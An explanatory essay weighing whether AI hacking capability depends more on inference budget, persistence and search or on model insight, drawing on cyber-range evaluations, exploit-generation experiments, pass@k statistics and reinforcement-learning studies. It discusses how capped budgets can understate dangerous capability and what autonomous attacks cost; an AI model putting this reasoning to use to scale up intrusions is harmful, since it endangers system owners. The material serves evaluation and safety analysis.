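# Does dangerous AI capability come from persistence and search rather than raw intelligence?

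## The question and the background it needs

An AI system's ability to do hazardous work, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, depends on both the model and how much work its operator lets it do. Since late 2025, people who study AI and security have disagreed about which matters more. Some think current models are good enough that results depend mainly on persistence (making useful progress over a long run) and search (generating many candidate solutions and keeping those that pass a check). Others think dangerous capability still comes mainly from better models, because a stronger model finds solutions that a weaker one will miss however long it runs.

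The answer matters most to the people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. They usually work from a test score, and the test's designers had to choose how long the model could work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compares a tight limit to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. A model may fail only because it reached the limit. If that is common, an attacker with more money than the tester could get more dangerous results from the same model. If models usually fail because they lack the ability, extra spending soon stops helping, and the main concern is the release of the next model.

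### Models, tokens and agents

The systems in question are large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text of their own. They read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A thousand tokens of English is about 750 words. Tokens are also the usual unit for measuring and pricing a model's work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million tokens the company's newest models read and $40 per million they write.

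A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. In the main experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, the smallest context window of any model was 200,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel.

On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, and the software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to propose the next action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this loop as what makes a system an agent, because it lets the system try one strategy, see the result and switch to another. The software around the model is called the scaffold, and it supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions.

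Scaffolds matter to the question because a long run soon produces more text than the context window can hold, and the run ends there unless the scaffold provides a way to continue. The scaffold that McFadyen and colleagues used relied on compaction. Once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier turns with a summary it wrote. A single run could then continue for 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the test, and for 100 million in one hacking exercise.

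Those figures are budgets, or limits on what an agent may use for one task. An evaluator can set a budget in turns of the loop, tokens, hours or money. Token budgets in this field generally count everything, including what the model reads and any reasoning it writes before answering. An agent rereads its accumulated context at every turn, so most of a large budget goes on rereading, and the totals sound more expensive than they are. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan put the cost of 30 million tokens at about $30 with Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025.

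### Training compute and inference compute

A model requires computation at two stages, when developers train it and when people use it. During training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how it responds. The first and largest part of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer uses this compute once for each model.

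Inference is any use of the finished model. Inference compute, which many authors call test-time compute, is the computation that a budget limits. Whoever runs the model decides how much to use and can change that amount without changing the model's weights. For example, the US developer OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute, meaning that it works along several lines at once. OpenAI generally treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as a strong guide to the Pro version, but it tests Pro separately in certain cases.

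The distinction also matters legally because the EU AI Act and several American measures have used training compute to single out models or companies, as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation sets a model tasks that stand in for harmful work and records how many it completes. The tasks may come from hacking, from biology or chemistry, or from the skills a system would need to operate without supervision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a system is safe to deploy. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, companies typically name a level of capability and the precautions they will take once a model reaches it. If a test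 stops too early and the score is too low as a result, a company could fail to take a precaution it had committed to.

Much of the evidence on budgets comes from hacking, partly because success there is easy to check. A few terms recur:

- A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. If the maker of the software does not yet know about it, it is a zero-day vulnerability.
- An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to do something the system is supposed to prevent. Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs, and a model may be much better at one than at the other.
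- A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a contained hacking exercise. In the version that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes, the model has to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. It either produces the flag or it does not.
- A cyber range is a larger simulation in which an attacker must link many different steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* uses two of them, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture and an industrial control system that takes seven.

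The corporate range, called The Last Ones, belongs to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its first technical results on dangerous capabilities in May 2024. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range. Evaluators score an agent by how many of the 32 steps it reaches, so partial progress earns credit. This makes the range better than a CTF for seeing whether a longer run is making progress.

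### How the question arose

The question would have seemed odd for most of the past decade, when AI improved mainly because developers trained larger models on more data. Then, as Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers began to get more of their gains from letting models process a problem for longer and training them to write out intermediate steps before answering. These "reasoning systems" improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

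At first, agents gained little from a bigger budget. An agent that lost track of what it had done, or could not recover from a mistake, would use the extra tokens without making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra budget "rarely changed results" until recently, because many models levelled off early and the additional tokens mostly added cost. Evaluators therefore had good reason to set modest caps, which also kept their tests affordable and easy to compare.

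AISI dates the change to November 2025. In work published in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, it found that recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual in the field. Older models also gained from the larger budgets, but by less, so the change was less sharp than the date suggests. AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long run, which suggests that the model explains at least part of the improvement.

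In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, extended the tests to software engineering, mathematics and medicine, and found that the benefit of a larger budget varied widely between benchmarks. At that year's ICML, a major machine-learning conference, Noam Brown argued in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that reporting a benchmark result as a single number hides trends that matter for safety.

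### Two readings of the same results

On the first reading, budget is now what limits an attacker. Heelan drew this conclusion in January 2026 from an experiment in which agents wrote exploits for a previously unknown flaw, reporting that "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models." Heelan expects that a group's ability to break into systems will soon depend on how many tokens it can process over time, rather than on how many hackers it employs. The claim holds only if the agent has a place to work, an automatic way to check whether it has succeeded, and enough basic competence to make sensible decisions. Heelan also warns that the target was far smaller and simpler than the equivalent component of a major web browser.

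*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) applies this idea to the economics of cybersecurity. Breunig was responding to AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its hacking ability. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and no other model completed it at all. Breunig was struck that none of the models given that budget showed signs of diminishing returns. If this continues, a defender will have to spend more tokens finding the holes in a system than attackers will spend exploiting them. Breunig compares this to proof of work, the scheme by which some cryptocurrencies reward whoever performs the most computation.

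The second reading starts from a flaw in that comparison. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, who writes as antirez, pointed out that enough guessing always solves a proof-of-work puzzle but may never find a bug. When a model is run repeatedly on the same code, the runs differ at first. But the code has a limited number of meaningful states, and the model has a limited number of meaningful ideas about them, so later runs increasingly repeat earlier ones. After that, the model's intelligence limits what it can find, and more runs hardly help. His example is a bug in the OpenBSD operating system that can be found only by combining several facts, each harmless on its own. In his view, a weaker model could run forever without making the connection, so the advantage will go to those with better models and earlier access to them. The evidence for this is one bug and an informal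 trial of weak models, with no count of the attempts.

These positions partly agree. Heelan grants that a model below some level of competence gains nothing from a larger budget, and antirez grants that repeated runs keep producing new findings until the model reaches its ceiling. They disagree about whether the tasks that matter are within the ceilings of current models. The Mythos Preview result fits both accounts, since scores were still rising with budget when the test stopped, but only the newest model finished.

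### How strong the models are now

The models have improved considerably since that exchange in April 2026. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic reports that in testing before release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. It also reports that they formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form that a computer can check line by line.

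Many older hacking tests can no longer measure this kind of progress. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes the experience of Armadin, a company that tests systems by attacking them with AI agents. Its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and by late 2025 its staff considered those benchmarks "useless". If a model passes a test on a small budget, the test cannot show what a large budget would add, so most of the useful evidence now has to come from harder tasks and longer runs with larger budgets.

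Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also catch up with closed models fairly quickly. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A company that sells access to a closed model can cap a customer's usage or cut the customer off. Nobody can do that to a person running a downloaded copy, whose usage is limited only by what they can spend on chips and electricity.

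## How persistence, search and insight differ

Heelan and antirez disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. If it covers everything that helps a model succeed, then persistence is a kind of intelligence and little of the dispute remains. The question can be tested only if persistence, search and insight are measured separately.

An evaluator can measure search by counting the different candidates an agent tries. A model that proposes the same idea in fifty runs has tried only one candidate. For whole attempts, the usual statistic is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

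An evaluator can measure persistence by plotting progress against tokens and seeing where the line goes flat. An agent that recovers from its mistakes will keep making progress for longer. If an agent with 30 million tokens makes no progress after the first two million, a larger budget will not help it.

Persistence alone does not guarantee that a search will find a solution. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) studied programs that build sequences of actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible next action. They proved that a program that always extends the most probable sequence can run forever and miss a solution. Suppose the first choice is between two equally likely branches. On one, every later step has a single option, so the path's probability stays at 1/2. On the other, each step splits again, so the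 paths soon fall to 1/4 or less. The program keeps extending the first branch forever, even if the solution is two steps along the other. An agent that keeps pursuing one plausible lead that goes nowhere fails in much the same way.

The more insight a model has, the fewer candidates it needs to try, on average, before it reaches a solution. The closest published measure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The score depends on how many moves a system needs to solve a game, compared with humans. The designers chose this measure partly because it penalises brute force. They also ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure that blind search could not get past the introductory levels.

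The measure counts only moves that change the game, so a model that tries a thousand ideas in its written reasoning and then makes one correct move gets the same score as a model that found the answer immediately. An evaluator therefore needs to count both the attempts that an agent submits to an outside check and the total tokens it uses. An attacker cares more about attempts if each failure might raise an alarm, and more about tokens if failures cost only money.

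This working sense of insight is also broader than some definitions of intelligence. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, memorising every documented type of software flaw does not make a model more intelligent. But a model that memorised them is just as dangerous as one that worked them out, so it makes sense to count stored knowledge as insight when judging danger.

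That choice affects how to read one of the best-known arguments for persistence. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek (2026) argues that most exploit development is not new science. Deep insight sometimes plays a part, but so do determination and luck, and an agent "never gets bored and will search forever if you tell it to". But Ptacek also stresses that a leading model starts with all the documented flaw types in its weights. The agent can use that knowledge to choose which few candidates to try first, so part of his argument for persistence is an argument for insight.

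### A task ten steps deep

Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a check at the end shows whether the whole sequence was right. If a model has ten plausible options at each step, there are 10^10, or 10 billion, possible sequences. If it can narrow the options to two at each step, there are 2^10, or 1,024.

If each of d steps has b options, there are b^d paths, so N tries can cover a task about log N / log b steps deep. Multiplying the number of tries by ten adds 1 / log₁₀ b steps, which is one step for the model with ten options and about 3.3 for the more insightful model with two.

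| Options per step | Paths through ten steps | Extra steps from ten times the budget | Most tries needed if each step can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 9 | 3,486,784,401 | 1.05 | 90 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 3.3 | 20 |

The last column shows the number of tries needed when the agent learns at every step whether it chose correctly. It can then settle one step before starting the next, so even the model with ten options needs at most 100 tries. Insight still helps, but it cuts the number of tries by a factor of five instead of nearly ten million. Ten times as many tries now cover a task with ten times as many steps. Persistence becomes more important, because the agent has to keep track of what it has settled and continue from there.

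Narrowing the options can also make the model discard the right one. If it keeps the right option 90% of the time at each of ten steps, it keeps the correct path to the end in only 35% of tasks. In the other 65%, it can't find that path however long it searches the remaining ones. This is one way to picture the ceiling that antirez describes.

The same reasoning works with probabilities for real models, whose options vary in number and quality. Orseau and colleagues fixed the endless-branch problem by having the program rank each path by its length divided by its probability, so that a long path loses priority unless it is very likely. They proved that if a solution is d steps long and the policy gives it probability π, the program examines at most d/π steps before finding a solution. For the model with two options, π is 1/1,024 and the limit is about 10,000 steps.

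For a tree this regular, the true number is nearer 2,000, as they point out. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) adds a lower limit for the same method, about 930 in this example. The two limits differ by about a factor of ten, while the two models differ by a factor of millions. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the upper limit to language models, treating each passage of reasoning as a step. On this account, a model's insight into a problem is the probability it assigns to a path that works.

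More attempts cannot always replace longer ones. If every attempt stops after a fixed number of steps, the expected work is at most that number divided by the combined probability of all solutions that fit within it. If no solution is that short, the combined probability is zero, and the agent will never succeed, however many times it restarts.

### Three hard cases

Search alone cannot feasibly find a random 128-bit key, even if a program reports instantly and without error whether each guess is right. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys, so a machine that checked a billion billion per second would need about five trillion years on average. Insight does not help either, because a truly random key has no pattern to exploit. A perfect verifier and unlimited patience are therefore not enough to make a task feasible. The problem must also have some structure that lets the agent rule out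 most candidates without trying them. Proof of work uses the same kind of puzzle, made small enough to solve.

A single score can mislead when it compares a tireless apprentice with a brilliant expert. Suppose the apprentice can narrow each of the ten steps to three options and the expert can narrow each to two. After 100 different tries, the expert has about a 10% chance of success and the apprentice about 0.2%, so a test capped at 100 tries would rank the expert higher. But if the expert then gives up and the apprentice works through all 59,049 paths, the apprentice is certain to succeed. The expert's weakness is much easier to fix than the apprentice's, because a scaffold that records the paths already tried and restarts the expert needs at most 924 more tries, while no simple loop gives the apprentice the expert's judgement.

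However, a person can supply the judgement by telling a weak model where to look. If a program has 1,000 files and a person names the one with the flaw, the hint may cut the search by a factor of 1,000, but the insight comes from the person. Software could instead start a separate run at every file, as Ptacek says a researcher at Anthropic did. Nobody then supplies any insight, but the operator pays for 1,000 runs. A fair test of the weak model has to count the work of finding the hint.

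An evaluator also has to check the answer. antirez reports that weak models sometimes name a real problem in the OpenBSD code without understanding how it leads to a failure, because they match the code to familiar types of bug. Somewhat stronger models raise fewer false alarms, so they are less likely to claim to have found this bug. Giving credit for the claim alone would make the weaker models appear to have more insight.

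### Speed, quality and the bitter lesson

Philosophers and computer scientists drew similar distinctions long before language models could run for hours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises three ways a mind could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is best at work that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

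A large budget resembles speed if one long run uses it, and collective intelligence if many separate runs share it. Insight is closer to quality. According to the guide, speed and numbers shouldn't be treated as interchangeable, because a person working ten times as fast would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one.

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued for the importance of quality by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. This is an older form of antirez's objection, but it assumes a very large gap between the two minds. The gap between one AI model and its successor may be small enough for extra time to close, though only measurement can show whether it is.

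Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. For AI, this means a big enough budget might produce insight indirectly, by funding research that leads to a better model. That is of little use to an attacker who has one model and wants results this month.

People on the persistence side often cite computer scientist Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation win in the end, while methods that build in human knowledge help for a time and then level off. In 1997, for example, a chess program beat the world champion through massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Ptacek expects general methods to overtake human expertise in finding software flaws too.

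But Sutton names both search and learning as methods that keep improving with computation. Learning is how a model acquires its insight. Go programs succeeded by combining search with a sense of which positions were good, which they learned by playing against themselves. Sutton was contrasting computation with knowledge that humans build in by hand. A developer who trains a better model and an operator who runs an old one for longer both rely on computation, so the bitter lesson does not favour either.

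### The argument that budget is the limit

The case for persistence and search has four premises:

1. In hazardous tasks, an agent can check its own attempts.
2. Where it can, a given model's success keeps rising with budget.
3. That rise matters more than the rise from using a better model.
4. Hostile actors can afford the budget and the failures.

If all four are true, budget is the main limit on danger.

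The premise about checking is most plausible for writing exploits, because the agent can run one and see whether it worked. Heelan says the check has to be automatic, fast and accurate. He also notes that an attacker can do this work offline and use only the finished exploit. Moving through a victim's network, keeping access and stealing data are different, because some of the search has to happen on the real system, where one wrong move can alert the defenders and end the operation.

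Heelan suggests watching the legitimate job of keeping a company's live systems running, which has the same difficulty because a mistaken command can destroy a database. If companies succeed in selling agents that fully automate that job using general-purpose models, the same models can probably automate more of an intrusion. The premise would fail if agents often rated their attempts as successful when an independent check showed they had failed. It would also fail if most serious harm depended on steps that could be tested only through a slow experiment, by a human expert or on the real target.

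The claim that success keeps rising needs to include how much the attempts cost. A language model that samples from its full range of possible next tokens gives every text a nonzero probability, so in theory enough runs will produce any solution short enough to fit. antirez's claim that a weak model will never understand the OpenBSD bug is defensible if it means that no attacker could afford the attempts required. Evidence against the claim that success keeps rising would be a success rate that levels off well short of 100%, even though the agent has a good verifier and room to continue. Runs that produce fewer and fewer new ideas would also be evidence against it.

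Whether budget matters more than a better model depends on how much better the model is. In the ten-step task, using a model that narrows each step to nine options instead of ten is worth less than tripling the budget. Using one that narrows each step to two is worth multiplying the budget by almost ten million. Small improvements matter more on longer tasks. Over 20 steps, going from ten options to nine is worth multiplying the budget by about eight. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same tools and plot their results against cost. If new models on small budgets regularly completed hazardous tasks that older ones could not complete on very large budgets, the premise would be false. How much inference compute can substitute for training compute also matters for legal thresholds.

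The affordability premise depends on what each successful attack costs and is worth, not just on the price of tokens. Breunig calculates that each of the ten Mythos Preview attempts on The Last Ones cost $12,500, or $125,000 in total. Three succeeded, so each success cost about $42,000. A criminal group could justify spending that on a valuable target but not on a small business with little to steal. Costs also fall with time, and Ptacek argues that agents can now attack in bulk the many dull, badly defended systems that were once protected because skilled attention was scarce. The premise would fail if the cost per success stayed above what the attack was worth, or if failed attempts regularly led to attackers being caught or losing access to the model.

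People draw a strong and a weak conclusion from these premises. The strong one is that insight hardly matters. Breunig comes closest to this view when he writes, "You don't get points for being clever. You win by paying more," but his claim depends on models continuing to find exploits as spending rises. The branching example is strong evidence against the strong conclusion where the agent gets feedback only at the end, because a modest gain in insight can then help more than any realistic increase in budget. The strong conclusion is more plausible where the agent can check each step.

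The weak form of the claim is that once a model has enough insight, the outcome depends on budget. This is close to Heelan's view, and it fits Ptacek's experience that the findings with the most impact tended to be boring. One researcher Ptacek consulted agreed that agents would produce working attacks on almost everything, but saw these as variations on well-documented attacks. Many techniques have never been written down, and the researcher thought it unclear whether agents could rediscover them. If they can't, a model might have enough insight for common attacks but too little for the rarest.

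Supporters of the weak form can explain away any failure by saying the model had not yet reached the required level of insight. That level varies with the task. A search with two options per step is manageable over ten steps, but over 30 steps it has more than a billion paths. To test the weak form, evaluators would have to say in advance which models have enough insight for a particular task, then raise the budget for all of those models. If the weak form is right, the gap between them should shrink as the budget grows. If the best model keeps its lead, or completes tasks that the others never do, insight is still the limit.

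## Many independent attempts

The second premise of the budget argument is that a model's success keeps rising with budget wherever it can check its attempts. The simplest way to spend a budget is to run the same model on the same task again and again, with no run knowing anything of the others. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

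A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, and about 95% in 300. When the success rate p is small, reaching 95% takes roughly 3/p attempts, so a task with a tenth of the success rate needs ten times as many.

However, evaluators usually publish an average over many tasks, which doesn't show what matters most here. The table compares three imaginary benchmarks on which a model scores 1% on the first attempt.

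| Attempts per task | Every task has p = 1% | Half have p = 2%, half have p = 0 | One in 100 has p = 100%, the rest p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 49.9% | 1% |

No number of attempts will solve more than half the tasks on the second benchmark. After ten attempts, its results still look almost the same as those on the first benchmark, so a short test could not reveal the ceiling. Putting the average p into the formula gives too high an answer whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

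### Estimating pass@k

An evaluator cannot see p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. The usual method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced an early OpenAI programming model, Codex, and a set of 164 programming problems to test it on. The obvious approach is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds. But that yields a single yes or no per problem, so the result can change a lot from one test to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n larger than k, counted the c successes, and calculated

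pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

Chen and colleagues show that putting c/n into the first formula in place of p gives too low an answer on average, because this shortcut amounts to drawing attempts from a pool and putting each one back, so the same failure can be drawn twice. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones. From those results, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83% with the shortcut and 92% with the proper estimator. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a laboratory that used the shortcut could make its model look better just by running more attempts.

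The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if someone repeated the whole experiment many times, but it can be badly wrong in any one experiment. If seven of the ten runs fail, every group of eight includes a success, so the estimate of pass@8 is 100%, even though ten runs are too few to establish that. If all ten runs fail, the estimate is zero for every k, and the evaluator needs a statistical bound instead.

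The best settings also depend on the number of attempts. A model's temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely next token. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. Testing a model with settings chosen for good first answers may therefore understate what it can do in 100 tries.

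### Why coverage follows a power law

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made repeated attempts a research topic. The team drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem from small and medium-sized models on mathematics and programming tasks, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, repeated attempts raised the coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, from 0.27% to 57%.

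Weak models were also sometimes better value. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. This comparison doesn't show how many faults the stronger model could fix with more attempts. When two sizes of Llama 3 were given equal computation, the smaller one covered more problems on three of the benchmarks, but the larger one nearly always did better on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

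The clearest failure was also on CodeContests, where every Pythia model scored zero after 10,000 attempts per problem, including one 75 times the size of Pythia-160M. The same number of attempts had greatly improved Pythia-160M's results on mathematics. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia had seen too little code in training. Gemma-2B, another small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the same CodeContests problems.

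Where coverage did rise, it often followed a smooth curve close to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts the remaining shortfall by about the same factor. This is surprisingly slow, because the formula for a single task predicts a much faster drop. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 cuts the chance of failure from 37% to 0.004%.

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) re-examined the Pythia results on 128 mathematics problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially as attempts increase. The power law appears only in the average, because the problems vary so much in difficulty. If p is the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, then after k attempts the model has probably solved most problems with p well above 1/k, and those left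 are mainly problems with p below it. The average then improves only as fast as the model solves these very hard problems.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), although no individual problem's failure rate follows that formula. Nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved, and 99 leave 1%. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved, under mild conditions, that the average failure rate shrinks like k^−b if and only if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1). A smaller b means that more problems have p close to 0. With b = 0.5, an operator needs 100 times as many attempts to cut failures by a factor of ten.

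The power law therefore partly reflects how people build benchmarks. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that it appears because designers deliberately include a wide range of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to publish a neat pattern. A different set of tasks could produce a different exponent, or no power law at all. The average curve is also a poor guide to any particular target. A criminal who will take any victim can benefit from the average success rate, but a spy who needs one specific system depends on the p of that system, which the benchmark does not measure.

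### Does reinforcement learning raise the ceiling?

If p is zero for some tasks, only a different model will solve them. Today's reasoning systems were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This may have raised p above zero on problems that the base model, the model before this stage, could never solve, or it may only have raised p on problems the base model already solved occasionally.

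Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second. They compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, longer training raised the score at one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score at 256 attempts. The trained models had become more reliable and less varied, and raising their temperature to restore the variety did not close the gap.

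The result is weaker in mathematics, because the marking program checks only the final answer, which a model with many tries may guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, an American competition, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four of six. These numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by luck.

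They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger model, did raise the whole curve. A distilled model stayed above its base at every k they tested. Their conclusion therefore applied to reinforcement learning as developers then practised it, and they said that longer training and work with tools might change it.

Reinforcement learning might get stuck because a problem on which every attempt fails gives the training nothing to reinforce, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. The model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its reach. The paper's remedy is a curriculum, which gives the training some outside structure so that some attempts begin to succeed.

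*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) responds to Yue and colleagues with experiments on tool use, varying both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed in each. Some questions need two searches in order. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first find out who the director is, so a thousand attempts with one search each will not help. On 100 such questions, the base model was slightly ahead at one attempt, but at 64 attempts the trained agent had solved 81 and the base model 77. The trained agent benefited more from extra attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues had found that extra attempts erased the trained model's lead and then put the base model ahead.

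Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do, but their evidence is thin. They tested a single model of seven billion parameters. After training, the agent solved five questions that the base model had not, and failed one that the base model had solved. They counted a question as beyond the base model if all 64 of its attempts failed, but a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 64 of them 53% of the time. They also found that training mostly shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already used, which is close to what Yue and colleagues said. The same agent showed no gain on mathematics, but its training included no mathematics, so this result is weak evidence about the original dispute.

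The newest study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), reproduced the original pattern but also showed that it was more complicated. The researchers ran a small Qwen3 base model and its trained version hundreds of times on each of 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text except where the two models' most likely next tokens differ. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice.

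| Model | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead had disappeared by 256 attempts. But the hybrid nearly matched the trained model at one attempt and beat it at 256, so what the model learned in training helped solve more problems once the base model supplied variety. Among 16 attempts at a problem, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average, the trained model in 3.2 and the hybrid in 9.7. The hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. The hybrid also has to run both models at every step.

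These scores also depend only on final answers. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 tries. Models don't guess evenly, but the base model's answers are more varied, so it gets more right by luck, which inflates its score at large k. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether training creates new abilities, because no finite number of attempts can show everything a model can produce.

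The dispute about ceilings matters for judging danger mainly when someone can make hundreds of attempts and tell which one worked. Training that raises the success rate from one attempt in 250 to one in five has added a great deal of insight, even if the base model could in theory have found the same solution. An attacker who planned to make only 20 attempts would see a new ability.

### Telling which attempt worked

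All the figures so far assume that somebody can pick out a correct attempt. Chen and colleagues pointed out that pass@k measures a model's score when an oracle picks the best attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, one version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers instead submitted only the program with the highest average probability per token, without running the tests, the score was 44.5%. A single attempt scored 37.7%, so most of the benefit of the extra 99 attempts came from using the tests to choose among them.

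Brown and colleagues found an even wider gap on mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried to pick out the right answers with a majority vote, a second model trained to score answers, and a combination of the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Majority voting fails on hard problems because a right answer that appears once in 1,000 attempts never wins. The scoring model could also use the reasoning behind each answer, which was usually sound for correct answers when the team checked it by hand, but it did little better. A stronger scoring model might pick out more of the right answers.

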